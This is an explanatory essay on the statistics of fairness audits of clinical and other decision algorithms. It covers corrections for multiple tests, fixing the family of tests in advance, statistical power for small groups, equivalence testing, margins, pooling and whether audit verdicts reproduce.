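Bovenzi and colleagues compared patients by four attributes (race, insurance, language and marital status) in two diseases and on two measures (pruning rate and reward loss). That makes 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 tests. If the groups did not differ and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or 56 percent. It would be 19 percent with four tests and 34 percent with eight.

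Comparing individual groups adds tests. The four racial groups form six pairs, the four marital groups another six, the three insurance groups three and the two language groups one. That is 16 pairs for each measure in each disease, or 64 tests in all. Repeating them at all three pruning levels in the study would make 192.

Broader audits require even more tests. *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) tries an audit procedure on synthetic patients, covering 16 diseases and 15 attributes, including income, education and housing. Testing every attribute in every disease takes 240 tests. If there were no disparities, a significance threshold of 0.05 would still produce 12 false alarms on average.

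An auditor who looks through every pair of groups and tests only the largest gap has in effect tested every pair, because chance alone will make some gap the largest. For this reason, *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?* (2026), an audit of a content-moderation system, highlights the largest gap in error rates but tests every pair and corrects for the full number of tests.

### Overall tests and pairwise follow-up

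A common way to limit the number of tests is to start with one overall test per attribute. Bovenzi and colleagues used analysis of variance to compare losses, and a chi-squared test can do the same for pruning rates. A low p-value shows that some groups differ but not which ones.

To find out which groups differ, the auditor compares them in pairs. Testing each of the six pairs of racial groups separately at 0.05 would give about a 20 percent chance of at least one false alarm, assuming large groups of equal size. Tukey's Honestly Significant Difference test, which Bovenzi and colleagues used, sets its threshold by how large the biggest gap among the groups would tend to be by chance. With four large groups, a pair has to differ by 2.57 standard errors instead of the usual 1.96, which keeps the chance of any false alarm among the six pairs at 5 percent.

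Tukey's test corrects for the pairwise comparisons within one attribute but not for tests of other attributes. The p-value of 0.026 for the gap between Black and white patients therefore accounts for six racial comparisons, but not for the tests of insurance, language and marital status. To correct for all four attributes, an auditor can run each Tukey test at a significance level of 0.05/4, or 0.0125. The Black–white gap would then no longer be significant, but the gap between Medicaid and Medicare patients (p = 0.0098) would be, as would all three gaps between single patients and other marital groups (p ≤ 0.0021).

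### Bonferroni, Holm and Benjamini–Hochberg

A family of tests is the group of tests across which an audit controls false alarms. The best-known corrections differ in which error rate they control and how strictly.

In the **Bonferroni** correction, the auditor divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With four tests and a 5 percent threshold, each p-value has to be at or below 0.0125. This keeps the family-wise error rate, the chance of at least one false alarm, at or below 5 percent. It works however the tests are related, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances.

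Under **Holm's correction**, the auditor sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest. To be significant, the smallest must be at or below 0.05/m, the next at or below 0.05/(m − 1), and so on. The auditor stops at the first p-value above its threshold and treats it and all later ones as not significant.

Holm's method also limits the family-wise error rate to 5 percent, however the tests depend on one another. If three of four null hypotheses are true, the method can have rejected at most one hypothesis, the false one, before its first false alarm. Its threshold at that point is therefore at most 0.05/3, and the chance that any of the three true hypotheses has a p-value that low is at most 5 percent. Holm's method rejects every hypothesis that Bonferroni rejects and sometimes more, so there is little reason to prefer Bonferroni except simplicity.

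**Benjamini–Hochberg** controls the false discovery rate, the average share of an audit's findings that are false alarms. The auditor again sorts the p-values, then finds the largest rank k whose p-value is at most 0.05 × k/m. That result and all those with smaller p-values count as findings. For p-values of 0.03 and 0.04, the thresholds are 0.025 and 0.05. Both results count because 0.04 is below its threshold, even though 0.03 is above its own.

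The choice of correction depends on how the findings will be used. A regulator who might penalize a hospital over a single disparity needs to control the family-wise error rate. A hospital team that screens 100 groups and reviews each flagged group by hand can tolerate a few false alarms, so it can use Benjamini–Hochberg, which will usually find more of the real disparities.

### The intensive-care results reworked

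Bovenzi and colleagues tested four attributes for losses in hypotension and reported overall p-values for three. They found no significant difference by language, so its p-value must be above 0.05. Their text and table differ on whether 0.007 is the p-value for insurance or language. The arithmetic is the same either way, and the next table follows the text.

| Attribute | p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
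|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marital status | 1.71 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.0125 | 0.0125 | 0.0125 |
| Insurance | 0.007 | 0.0125 | 0.0167 | 0.0250 |
| Race | 0.036 | 0.0125 | 0.0250 | 0.0375 |
| Language | Above 0.05 | 0.0125 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |

Marital status and insurance survive every correction. Race survives only Benjamini–Hochberg, and only narrowly.

An auditor could choose a larger family than these four tests. Adding the losses in sepsis makes eight tests, and adding the pruning rates as well makes 16. The only added result with a p-value below 0.05 is the higher pruning rate for Hispanic patients with sepsis, at between 0.01 and 0.05.

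| Family | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losses in hypotension (4 tests) | Marital status, insurance | Marital status, insurance | Marital status, insurance, race |
| Losses in both diseases (8 tests) | Marital status | Marital status, possibly insurance | Marital status, insurance |
| Losses and pruning rates in both diseases (16 tests) | Marital status | Marital status | Marital status |

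In the family of eight tests, race is not significant under any of the three corrections. Whether insurance is significant under Holm depends on rounding, because the threshold is 0.05/7, or 0.00714, and the published p-value of 0.007 could stand for anything from 0.0065 to 0.0075. In the family of 16, only marital status remains significant.

The result for marital status would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for nearly 300 million tests, so chance is a very poor explanation. Correcting for multiple tests cannot rule out other explanations, such as differences in age.

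### Fixing the family in advance

The racial gap counts as a finding in one family of tests but not in another, and the p-values are no basis for preferring either. Someone who chooses the family after seeing the p-values can therefore choose the conclusion. For example, a critic of the hospital could test only losses in hypotension and use Benjamini–Hochberg, while the hospital's lawyers could insist on including all 16 tests.

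A sensible family contains every test that the auditor would use to support the same conclusion. The intensive-care study's main conclusion, that pruning rates are similar but losses are unequal, draws on both measures and both diseases, which favors the family of 16. A study designed only to compare losses in hypotension could justify a family of four if the auditor wrote down that plan before seeing the data.

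Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, gives an example where the number of tests decided the result. COMPAS predicts whether US criminal defendants will reoffend. Coston tested whether its scores predict re-arrest better than they predict a defendant's race, and better than they predict whether the defendant is under 25. With two tests, Holm's first threshold is 0.025. The p-value for race was 0.025504, so COMPAS failed. If Coston had tested only race, COMPAS would have passed at the 0.05 threshold.

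Retraining a model adds tests. If a developer keeps retraining a model that failed its audit until a version passes, that pass means little. Coston recommends adding any fallback models to the family before the first test. In an analysis of law-school admissions, the family included four tests across an ordinary model, one trained to hide race, and one trained to hide gender. Both gender tests passed and both race tests failed, including the test of the model trained to hide race.

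Auditors also have to decide whether to correct for testing several organizations. Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, audited 34 car insurers in Illinois and decided to correct for multiple tests of the same company but not for the number of companies, because each verdict concerns only one company. The same reasoning would apply to hospitals. But if all 34 companies were compliant, testing each at the 0.05 level would still flag 1.7 of them on average, so the count of flagged companies needs its own correction before anyone uses it to describe the industry. Huang and Hooker also recommend that auditors choose the fairness criterion, control variables, margins and method for calculating standard errors before examining the data.

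### Dependent data and dependent tests

**Repeated steps from one patient.** Corrections for multiple tests assume that each p-value is valid to begin with. In treatment records this often fails, because the same patient contributes many steps. Suppose each patient has 20 steps, and the correlation between any two of a patient's losses is 0.3. The 20 steps then carry only as much information as

20 / (1 + 19 × 0.3) ≈ 3

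independent ones. An auditor who treats all 20 as independent will underestimate the standard error by a factor of about 2.6 and get a false alarm about 45 percent of the time instead of 5. The usual remedies are to average over each patient first or to use standard errors that allow for clusters of related steps. Bovenzi and colleagues define the loss as an average over a stay, which avoids most of the problem. The risk is greater with data like Waymark's, which contain about 16 decisions per patient.

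The sample can also be smaller than it looks because only some cases are relevant to the measure. *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?* compares false positives using only the items that were actually safe, since counting every item would overstate the sample size. Likewise, a test of needless escalations in prior authorization should count only the requests that nurses approved.

**Overlapping groups.** The same person can be Black, single and on Medicaid. If single patients are more likely to be on Medicaid, the gaps by marital status and insurance may partly be the same gap. Bonferroni and Holm remain valid when groups overlap. Benjamini–Hochberg is valid if the tests are independent, and under some forms of positive dependence, but not in general. A stricter version, which divides every threshold by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, is valid under any dependence. In the family of four hypotension tests,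 it lowers the threshold for race from 0.0375 to 0.018, and the race gap is no longer significant. The insurance gap remains significant because its p-value is still below its new threshold of 0.012.

**Estimates from the same sample.** An auditor may want to compare two estimates that come from the same records, such as a group's loss with and without pruning. The variance of the difference between two estimates b₁ and b₂ is

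Var(b₁ − b₂) = Var(b₁) + Var(b₂) − 2·Cov(b₁, b₂).

If the estimates are independent, the last term is zero. If they come from the same sample, they usually rise and fall together, so leaving out the last term makes the difference look more uncertain than it is.

Huang and Hooker found that ignoring the covariance between two estimates could reverse the result of an audit. They used insurers' price quotes for the same driver in 923 Illinois zip codes to test whether a measure of local accident costs was acting as a stand-in for race. They estimated the effect of local costs on the premium with and without a variable identifying zip codes where most residents are not white. If adding that variable changes the estimated effect, the estimate without it had included part of the racial difference. The change was not significant for any of the 34 insurers when they treated the two estimates as independent,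 but it was significant for all of them when they accounted for the covariance. They flagged the 16 insurers for which the change also exceeded their 10 percent minimum (one passage in the paper gives the number as 17).

The exact figures need caution. The corrected formula, as printed, uses the price where one would expect the regression residual. If the analysis uses the logarithm of the premium, as it appears to, this formula would give different standard errors for prices in cents than for prices in dollars, even though the estimated effects would be the same. The 34 results are also not independent, since they use the same zip codes and include several companies from the same insurance groups. The general point about covariance still holds. For pruning, the simplest solution is to calculate the difference between the two losses for each patient, then compare the average difference across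 groups.

### Combinations of attributes

An audit that tests race and sex separately can miss a problem that affects only Black women. Testing combinations can reveal the problem, but it requires many more tests on smaller groups. The four attributes in the intensive-care study produce 62 combinations of two values, such as Black and on Medicaid. If race and insurance were unrelated, the 4,488 hypotension patients would include about 19 Black and 7 Hispanic patients on Medicaid.

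Auditors can also easily mistake two separate gaps for an interaction, which is an effect specific to the combination of attributes. Suppose the average loss is 0.01 larger for Black patients and 0.02 larger for patients on Medicaid. If the two gaps add up, Black patients on Medicaid will have an average loss 0.03 larger than the reference group. This gap is larger than either separate gap, but there is an interaction only if it differs from their sum.

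In *LLM GerryMandering*, Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026) had language models rate 10,000 invented Indian people on questionnaires about personality, anxiety and depression. Each person had six attributes, including caste, religion and gender identity, and 738 combinations of two attribute values each described at least 50 people. Many earlier audits report intersectional bias when a combination fares worse than each of its parts. Rahul and colleagues applied this criterion to synthetic data with no interactions between attributes, using a common test that randomly reassigns the attributes, and got an average of 66.1 false positives per dataset.

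Their own method works as follows.

1. Fit a regression in which every attribute value has its own effect and the effects only add up.
2. For each combination, measure how far the average answers are from the regression's prediction.
3. Create 2,000 artificial datasets by keeping the predictions and randomly flipping the signs of the errors, which removes any interactions but keeps the separate effects.
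4. Record the largest standardized distance in each artificial dataset, and flag a real combination only if its distance exceeds 95 percent of these maximums.

The last step controls the family-wise error rate. Because all 738 distances in an artificial dataset come from the same people, the maximums also reflect how the overlapping combinations depend on each other. The Bonferroni correction does not account for this dependence, so it is often stricter than necessary.

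On the same kind of synthetic data, the method produced 0.09 false flags per dataset. When Rahul and colleagues planted real interactions, the method found 84 percent of them. The older criterion found 32 percent, even after they gave it a better test that fixed its false alarms.

The results were worse when the answers were whole numbers on a short scale. The method then raised at least one false flag in 20 percent of datasets instead of the intended 5 percent, although most of the rival methods did so in more than 95 percent. Rounding can create small interactions even when the underlying effects are additive. Pruning decisions raise a similar difficulty because they are yes or no. If the pruning rate is 10 percent in the reference group and each of two attributes doubles it, patients with both have a rate of 40 percent. This is an interaction on an additive scale, where the separate effects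 would give 30 percent, but not on a multiplicative scale. The auditor has to choose the scale in advance, along with the family of tests.

An audit can miss a real effect in a group that is too small to test. A hospital can't choose its patients' attributes. Rahul and colleagues could give their invented people almost any mix, but even in their data, 47 combinations of caste and social class were too small to test. A separate experiment, which changed only those two attributes in otherwise identical descriptions, found an interaction between caste and class in 12 of 13 models.

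A group can be harmed even when there is no interaction. In the example above, Black patients on Medicaid have the largest loss of any group, although the gaps for race and insurance simply add together. An auditor should report both the total gap for each combination, which shows who is worst off, and the interaction, which shows whether fixing the separate gaps would be enough.

### Methods for flagging groups

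Several methods published in 2026 search many groups for disparities and are designed to limit false positives. *FairTree* (2026) searches for groups in which a model's errors are unusually large and uses a Bonferroni correction. In its simulations, a competing method, SliceLine, could be tuned to detect real differences, but this severely inflated its false-positive rate.

Tang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing*, test whether each group's disparity exceeds a tolerance set in advance. If the observed disparity is above the tolerance, their method reweights the records just enough to lower the disparity to the tolerance. The more uneven the weights have to be, the stronger the evidence of a violation. The test gives a p-value for each group, and the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure then selects the groups to flag.

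In simulations with a target of 5 percent, the average share of false flags never exceeded 1.6 percent. When the true disparities were 0.125 and 0.375 and the tolerance was 0.05, the method flagged 76 percent of the violating groups. These simulations had only two groups, so they are weak evidence about large audits. The proof that the method controls false flags also assumes that the groups don't overlap. Tang and colleagues nevertheless applied it to COMPAS data with overlapping groups, where it flagged women under 25 and white defendants over 45. COMPAS's high-risk ratings were correct less often than average for these groups.

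*Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026), a later paper by three of the same researchers, proposes a strict test for formally certifying a violation and more sensitive tests for early warning. The researchers simulated 1,000 people in 26 non-overlapping groups of about 38, with a tolerance of 0.25 standard deviations, and applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction to each test. The table compares the strict test with the most sensitive one on normally distributed data.

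| Simulated situation | Result | Strict test | Most sensitive test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disparity in any group | Audits with at least one false flag | 0% | 30% |
| Every group exactly at the tolerance | Audits with at least one false flag | 5% | 90% |
| Half the groups 0.25 above the tolerance | Violating groups found | 19% | 58% |
| Half the groups 0.25 above the tolerance | Average share of flags that were false | 4% | 16% |
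| Every group 0.5 above the tolerance | Violating groups found | 91% | 95% |

The strict test missed four in five of the moderate violations. The sensitive test found most of them, but it also flagged a disparity in 30 percent of the audits where there was none.

Some of those alarms are just noise. One part of the sensitive test compares two halves of each group's own records, which gives no information about how the group differs from other groups. In large samples, this part alone triggers an alarm 5 percent of the time. An auditor could do better by running the strict test at a looser threshold. By the formulas that Tang and colleagues derive for a single large group, the sensitive test has a 12.6 percent chance of flagging a group exactly at the tolerance and a 38 percent chance of flagging one that exceeds it by one standard error. If the strict test were loosened to flag the first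 group equally often, it would flag the second 44 percent of the time.

### Screening and confirmation

One objection to correcting for multiple tests is that it hides real harm. Every correction that reduces false alarms also makes real disparities harder to find, especially for small groups, whose p-values are rarely very low. Correction also penalizes thorough auditors, because each attribute they add makes every finding harder to establish. A developer could exploit this by padding an audit with comparisons that nobody expects to show a difference. Adding 12 such tests to the four for hypotension would make the insurance gap statistically non-significant under all three corrections.

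This objection applies when the null hypothesis is that the algorithm is fair. Coston's null hypothesis is instead that the algorithm predicts the wrong thing. The correction therefore makes it harder to clear a flawed algorithm, and adding unnecessary tests to the audit would only hurt the developer.

Where the null hypothesis is fairness, an auditor can give the most important comparison more statistical power by allotting it a larger share of the permitted error. For example, race could have a threshold of 0.04 and the other three attributes 0.0033 each, which still add up to 0.05. With these thresholds, race and marital status would count as findings in hypotension, but insurance would not. The auditor would have to set the shares before seeing the data and should base them on outside information, such as earlier evidence of racial disparities in the same treatment.

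A more general solution is to separate screening from confirmation. The auditor first tests every comparison at a lenient threshold, treats the differences that pass as leads, and then tests only those leads on new data. If there were no real differences, screening 16 comparisons at 0.05 would produce 0.8 false leads on average. Testing each lead again at 0.05 would leave an average of 0.04 false findings, even without a further correction. The data have to be new because a chance pattern in the original records would still be there in a second test.

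The intensive-care study would yield four leads: the three gaps in hypotension and the higher pruning rate for Hispanic patients with sepsis. In a new sample, Holm's thresholds for four tests would be 0.0125, 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05. A p-value of 0.036 for the racial gap in losses would pass, at the 0.05 threshold, only if the other three leads had already met their thresholds.

Gathering that sample could take a long time. The Boston hospital's records cover more than a decade of admissions but include few Black patients with hypotension, so the new data would probably have to come from other hospitals. Meanwhile, a hospital with a screening alert can review charts, or suspend pruning for the affected group if that is safe, because both steps are easy to reverse if the gap turns out to be a false alarm.

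## Small groups and the gap between "no difference found" and "equal"

Corrections for multiple tests protect against false alarms, but an audit of small groups can still miss a real difference. Bovenzi and colleagues took non-significant results as evidence that poorly rated stays are spread evenly across groups and that departing from consensus harms all sepsis patients equally. Neither conclusion follows, because a non-significant gap might reflect a substantial real difference just as easily as chance.

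Roy and colleagues note that an audit can find no disparity for at least three reasons. There may be none, the auditor may have examined the wrong features, or the group may be too small for the test. The printed result looks the same in all three cases.

### The smallest detectable gap

The power of a test is its chance of detecting a difference of a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80 percent. When two groups have pruning rates near p, the smallest gap that a test can detect with 80 percent power is about

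(1.96 + 0.84) × √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)),

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of patients. The 1.96 comes from the 0.05 significance level and the 0.84 from the 80 percent power. The square root is the standard error of the gap.

The hypotension data include 122 Hispanic and 3,843 white patients. The method prunes half of all stays, so the overall pruning rate p is 0.5 and the standard error of the difference between the two groups' rates is 4.6 percentage points. The smallest detectable gap is therefore 2.8 × 4.6, or about 13 points. If 50 percent of white patients' stays were pruned, the rate for Hispanic patients would have to be at least about 63 percent or at most about 37 percent for the test to be likely to detect the difference.

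Correcting for multiple tests raises these figures. The next table applies the Bonferroni correction to the study's 16 overall tests and to its 64 pairwise comparisons.

| Group compared with white patients | Patients | Smallest detectable gap, one test | 16 tests | 64 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hispanic, hypotension | 122 | 12.9 points | 17.5 | 19.3 |
| Asian, hypotension | 174 | 10.9 | 14.7 | 16.3 |
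| Black, hypotension | 349 | 7.8 | 10.6 | 11.7 |
| Hispanic, sepsis | 219 | 9.7 | 13.1 | 14.5 |
| Asian, sepsis | 264 | 8.8 | 12.0 | 13.3 |
| Black, sepsis | 812 | 5.3 | 7.2 | 8.0 |

Even without a correction, a real 5-point gap in hypotension would reach significance only 19 percent of the time for Hispanic patients and 43 percent of the time for Black patients. Doubling the number of white patients would lower the smallest detectable gap for Hispanic patients only from 12.9 to 12.8 points.

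A large dataset can still contain very small groups. *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size* describes a study of acute kidney injury with 20,413 patients, 508 of whom were Asian. A standard calculation gave a minimum sample of 511 patients for building a prediction model. A random sample of that size would include about 13 Asian patients.

### Why rare harms need larger samples

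Some measures use only part of a group, which makes the sample even smaller. If 15 percent of the 122 Hispanic patients died, a comparison of pruning rates among patients who died would include only about 18 Hispanic patients.

In Roy and colleagues' synthetic data, the size of an attribute's gap correlated only moderately with how often the gap reached significance (rank correlation of 0.56). Dividing each gap by the smallest gap the test could detect raised the correlation to 0.78. A list of significant attributes therefore partly reflects which groups are large enough to test.

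The problem is worse for rare harms. In each row of the next table, the rate is one-fifth higher in the second group. The last column gives the number of patients needed in each group to detect this difference with 80 percent power.

| What the auditor compares | Rates | Patients per group |
|---|---|---|
| Pruning | 50% and 60% | 385 |
| A common harm | 10% and 12% | 3,800 |
| A rare harm | 1% and 1.2% | 43,000 |

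These figures apply to a simple comparison of how often the harm occurs. To compare downstream harm in a trial that assigned half of each group to pruning, the auditor would estimate the effect of pruning in each group and subtract one estimate from the other. Detecting a gap of the same size this way would take about four times as many patients.

### Tests in place of fixed thresholds

Many audits calculate one number for each group and compare it with a fixed threshold. Ferrara (2026) argues in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* that this causes false alarms in small groups and missed disparities in large ones. The four-fifths rule has both problems. Suppose an algorithm keeps a treatment for half of all patients, whatever their group. A group of 10 would fail the rule 17 percent of the time by chance. But a group of 10,000 with a rate of 45 percent would pass,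 although chance could not plausibly explain a gap that large.

In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) propose a test whose method depends on how many people received each decision, inside and outside the group. If all four counts are at least 30, the test uses the usual large-sample formula. Otherwise, it uses a Bayesian method. This method starts by assuming that all combinations of the four shares are equally plausible, updates that assumption with the counts, and draws many possible values of the gap. It reports a disparity if the middle 95 percent of those values excludes zero.

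Ferrara and colleagues also calculate when a group is too small for any result to count as evidence. If an algorithm prunes half of all records, a group of 10 must lose at least 9 before the test indicates a disadvantage. If the algorithm prunes 90 percent of records, the smallest group for which the test can indicate a disadvantage has 35 members, and all 35 must lose their records.

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) turns the same kind of interval into a score called the significant excess, which is the distance from zero to the nearer end of the interval, or zero if the interval includes zero. For a gap of 12 points with an interval from 4 to 20, the score is 4 points. Using this score prevents developers from making a model less accurate to correct gaps that are only noise. But wider intervals can only lower the score, so an organization can look fairer by collecting less data.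 Because a score of zero can mean that the gap is tiny or that the group is too small to assess, an auditor who averages the scores should also report how many groups were too small.

### Equivalence testing

All these tests are designed to detect a difference. To support a claim that two groups are treated alike, an auditor needs an equivalence test. Its null hypothesis is that the gap is at least as large as a margin fixed in advance, and the auditor needs evidence that the gap is smaller. The method comes from drug regulation, where manufacturers use it to show that a generic drug matches the original. *Through the looking glass* explains that proving exact equality would take an infinite sample, so investigators have to choose a margin.

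The usual procedure is two one-sided tests. With a margin of 5 points, one tests whether the gap is above −5 and the other whether it is below +5. If both are significant at the 0.05 level, the 90 percent confidence interval for the gap lies entirely between −5 and +5.

Huang and Hooker use this framework for insurance prices and allow three verdicts, which they call pass, fail and insufficient information. For pruning rates, the verdicts are as follows:

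- Equivalent: the whole interval lies within the margin.
- Different: the whole interval lies beyond the margin on one side.
- Inconclusive: the interval includes gaps on both sides of a margin.

The next table applies these rules to four hypothetical audits with a margin of 5 points. The groups in audit C are about as large as the Hispanic and white groups in the hypotension data.

| Audit | Group sizes | Pruning rates | Gap in points (90% interval) | Ordinary p-value | Verdict |
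|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4,000 and 4,000 | 51% and 50% | 1 (−0.8 to 2.8) | 0.37 | Equivalent |
| B | 2,000 and 2,000 | 60% and 50% | 10 (7.4 to 12.6) | Below 0.001 | Different |
| C | 125 and 4,000 | 52% and 50% | 2 (−5.5 to 9.5) | 0.66 | Inconclusive |
| D | 10,000 and 10,000 | 52% and 50% | 2 (0.8 to 3.2) | 0.005 | Equivalent |

An ordinary test would find no significant difference in A or C, but only A provides evidence that the rates are similar. In D, the difference is statistically significant but small enough for the rates to count as equivalent.

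An inconclusive result can still be useful. If the interval runs from 1 to 9 points, there is probably some disparity, but it may or may not exceed the margin. In their work on tolerance-based auditing, Tang and colleagues therefore report a lower confidence bound for the disparity. A bound above the tolerance certifies a violation, while a bound between zero and the tolerance shows only that some disparity exists.

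The hypotension study could not have shown that pruning rates for Hispanic patients were equivalent within a 5-point margin. The 90 percent interval would have extended about 7.6 points on either side of the estimate, too wide to fit within the margin. For Black patients it would have extended 4.6 points, and the study would have had only an 11 percent chance of showing equivalence even if the true rates were identical. To have an 80 percent chance for Hispanic patients, the study would have needed about 1,100 of them, nine times as many as it had.

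The required sample also grows as the true gap approaches the margin. In Huang and Hooker's formula, it is inversely proportional to the square of the distance between the two, so with a 5-point margin, showing equivalence takes 25 times as many patients when the true gap is 4 points as when it is zero. When the true gap is zero, the formula underestimates the sample because it accounts for only one of the two tests. At a pruning rate of 50 percent, it gives about 1,240 patients per group, which provides 60 percent power, while the intended 80 percent requires about 1,700.

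If an auditor declares an algorithm fair only when every group passes, the tests need no correction for multiple comparisons. A group whose true difference is beyond the margin has at most a 5 percent chance of passing by mistake, and the algorithm cannot pass unless that group does. However, one small group can keep the overall verdict inconclusive. A developer might then be tempted to leave that group out or merge it with others, so the auditor should fix the list of groups in advance.

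### Setting the margin

The margin sets how large a disparity is acceptable, so choosing it is a clinical and ethical decision. *Equivalence and noninferiority trials*, a guide to drug trials, defines the margin as the largest clinically acceptable difference and recommends justifying it before the trial. It also notes that patients and clinicians may disagree about what is acceptable. *Quality of reporting of clinical non-inferiority and equivalence randomised trials* found a justification for the margin in only a quarter of trial reports.

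A developer has an interest in a wide margin, so a regulator or hospital committee with no stake in the product is better placed to choose it, with advice from clinicians and from patients in the groups concerned. Huang and Hooker took one of their margins from a draft Colorado regulation that set a threshold of 5 percent for price gaps. All 34 Illinois insurers in their analysis failed the resulting test. Drivers in mostly non-white zip codes paid $34 to $158 more per year than drivers in comparable white zip codes.

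An equivalence margin chosen for one measure does not carry over to another. Selvaraj and colleagues used a margin of 5 percentage points for errors in prior authorization, where the usual harm is a delay. If an audit used the same margin for deaths and had enough patients, it could classify mortality rates of 10 and 14 percent as equivalent, even though one group had 40 more deaths per 1,000 patients.

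For the earlier drug that saves 5 of every 100 patients, a 5-point margin for pruning corresponds to 0.25 points for deaths. With mortality of 10 percent, showing equivalence within 0.25 points would take about 247,000 patients per group, compared with 1,700 for the pruning rates. Estimating deaths from pruning rates would avoid the larger sample, but only if the drug helps the pruned patients equally in both groups.

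Drug trials also provide an upper limit for the equivalence margin, the largest difference that still counts as equivalent. *Equivalence and noninferiority trials* recommends a margin smaller than the lower 95 percent confidence limit for the standard treatment's benefit over a placebo. If that lower limit is 3 lives saved per 100 patients, a margin of 3 percentage points in death rates would let one group lose that entire benefit and still count as equivalent.

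### Partial pooling

Instead of analyzing each small group alone, an auditor can combine its data with information from other groups. This is partial pooling, or shrinkage. *MESD* (2026), which measures whether explanations of a model's decisions are equally stable across groups, uses a simple version:

pooled estimate = w × (group's own average) + (1 − w) × (overall average), with w = n/(n + λ).

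Here n is the group size and λ sets the strength of the pooling. Suppose λ is 100, the overall pruning rate is 50 percent, and two groups, one of 400 and one of 20, each have an observed rate of 70 percent. The larger group has a weight of 0.8 and a pooled estimate of 66 percent. The smaller group has a weight of one-sixth and a pooled estimate of 53 percent.

Pooling makes the estimate for the small group much less variable. If the group's true rate is 50 percent, the typical error falls from 11 points to 2, but if the true rate is 70 percent, the typical error rises from 10 points to 17, because pooling pulls the estimate most of the way back to the average. Pooling is therefore least accurate for unusual groups, which are the ones an audit is meant to find. When most patients are white, as in the intensive-care data, the overall average is close to the white average, so pooling makes disparities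 look smaller.

Researchers use more elaborate shrinkage methods to estimate treatment effects in trials. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) distinguishes models that pool across one attribute at a time from those that include every attribute at once. It cites evidence from pairs of identical late-stage trials that shrinkage can predict results better than separate estimates for each group. Better accuracy on average doesn't guarantee a better estimate for any particular group, so an auditor who pools should also publish the unpooled estimates.

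Very small groups may also need different formulas for their confidence intervals. *meval* (2025), a statistical toolkit for evaluating models, changes how it calculates the interval for how well a model ranks patients when there are 50 or fewer cases, because the standard intervals are unreliable at that size.

### Whether verdicts reproduce

An audit's verdict can also change when the patients and the model stay the same. In *Same Model, Different People* (November 2026), Zhang and Chu tested whether audits give the same results when only the computing setup changes. They kept the trained models, records, decision thresholds and audit code fixed. In some runs they changed only how the processor rounded and added numbers. In others they used the lower-precision setups that companies often choose to save time and memory, which can also change the software or round the model's stored values.

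The records covered income, employment, mortgage applications and hospital readmission. Zhang and Chu first audited three kinds of conventional model and a language model with 4 billion parameters. Changing the arithmetic alone affected at most 41 of the language model's 204,204 decisions and none of the 228 audit verdicts under the planned tests. An 8-bit setup changed 3,654 decisions. Together, the lower-precision setups changed 25 verdicts.

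| Type of verdict | Verdicts | Changed by a lower-precision setup |
|---|---|---|
| Gap within 5 points or not | 60 | 6 |
| Gap statistically significant or not | 60 | 5 |
| Selection rates equivalent or not | 30 | 2 |
| Ranking of models | 48 | 12 |
| Four-fifths rule | 30 | 0 |

Six of the 60 pass-or-fail verdicts changed, all of them among the 17 whose 95 percent interval had included the 5-point limit. Zhang and Chu noticed this pattern after seeing the results, then set the rule before testing a larger language model with 24 billion parameters. In that test, 2 of the 5 verdicts whose interval included the limit changed, and none of the other 15 did.

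Both changes came from one audit of employment predictions for men and women. At full precision, the larger model selected 45 percent of people, and the gap in selection rates was 5.7 points, so it failed. The 8-bit version selected 54 percent, had a gap of 4.2 points and passed. When Zhang and Chu made it select the same number of people as the original, the gap was 5.4 points and it failed again. The interval for the original gap ran from 4.3 to 7.0 points, so under the three-verdict rule, the original result would have been inconclusive.

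A verdict can change even when its interval is clear of the limit. At another threshold, which Zhang and Chu explored later, a verdict changed even though its interval had excluded 5 points. One verdict of equivalence also disappeared although its interval had been inside the margin. Retraining causes more instability than arithmetic does, and retraining one of the conventional models from a different random starting point changed 6 of its 60 verdicts.

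Small groups make these problems worse. For a third of the statistics from the conventional models, changing one person's decision moved the result by more than 0.1 points. Zhang and Chu recommend that the auditor list the acceptable computing setups before scoring, then report the range of results across them separately from the sampling interval. If the audited company chose the setup, it could pick one that passes.

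### A reporting template

Missing demographic data can also change a verdict. Suppose the smaller group in audit C has 125 Hispanic patients, 65 of whom had their records pruned, and another 300 patients have no recorded race. If 25 of those 300 were Hispanic patients whose records were all pruned, the true rate would be 90 out of 150, or 60 percent instead of 52. The confidence interval doesn't account for this uncertainty. In their table of patient characteristics, Bovenzi and colleagues give no marital status for 75 of the hypotension patients. The table's four racial groups add up to the full 4,488, so it doesn't show how many patients, if any, they excluded because of unknown race.

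The template below uses audit C as an example, with invented figures for deaths.

| Item | What to report | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Group sizes | Patients in each group, and how many had the outcome | 125 Hispanic patients, 18 deaths; 4,000 white patients, 560 deaths |
| Rate measure | Pruning rate in each group, and the gap with its interval | 52% and 50%; gap 2 points (−5.5 to 9.5) |
| Outcome-based measure | Outcomes in each group, the alternative used for comparison, and the gap with its interval | Deaths 14.4% and 14.0%; gap 0.4 points (−4.8 to 5.6); no estimate of deaths caused by pruning |
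| Margins | One for each measure, with who set it, when and why | Pruning 5 points, deaths 0.25 points; set by a hospital committee before the analysis |
| Smallest detectable gap | The gap that the test would find with 80% power | 12.7 points for pruning |
| Family of tests | Every planned comparison, and the correction | 16 tests for differences, Holm's correction |
| Missing attribute data | Number of patients with no recorded group, and how far they could change the result | 300 patients with no recorded race; if 25 were Hispanic and pruned, the rate would be 60% |
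| Pooling | Estimates with and without pooling, and the weights | No pooling |
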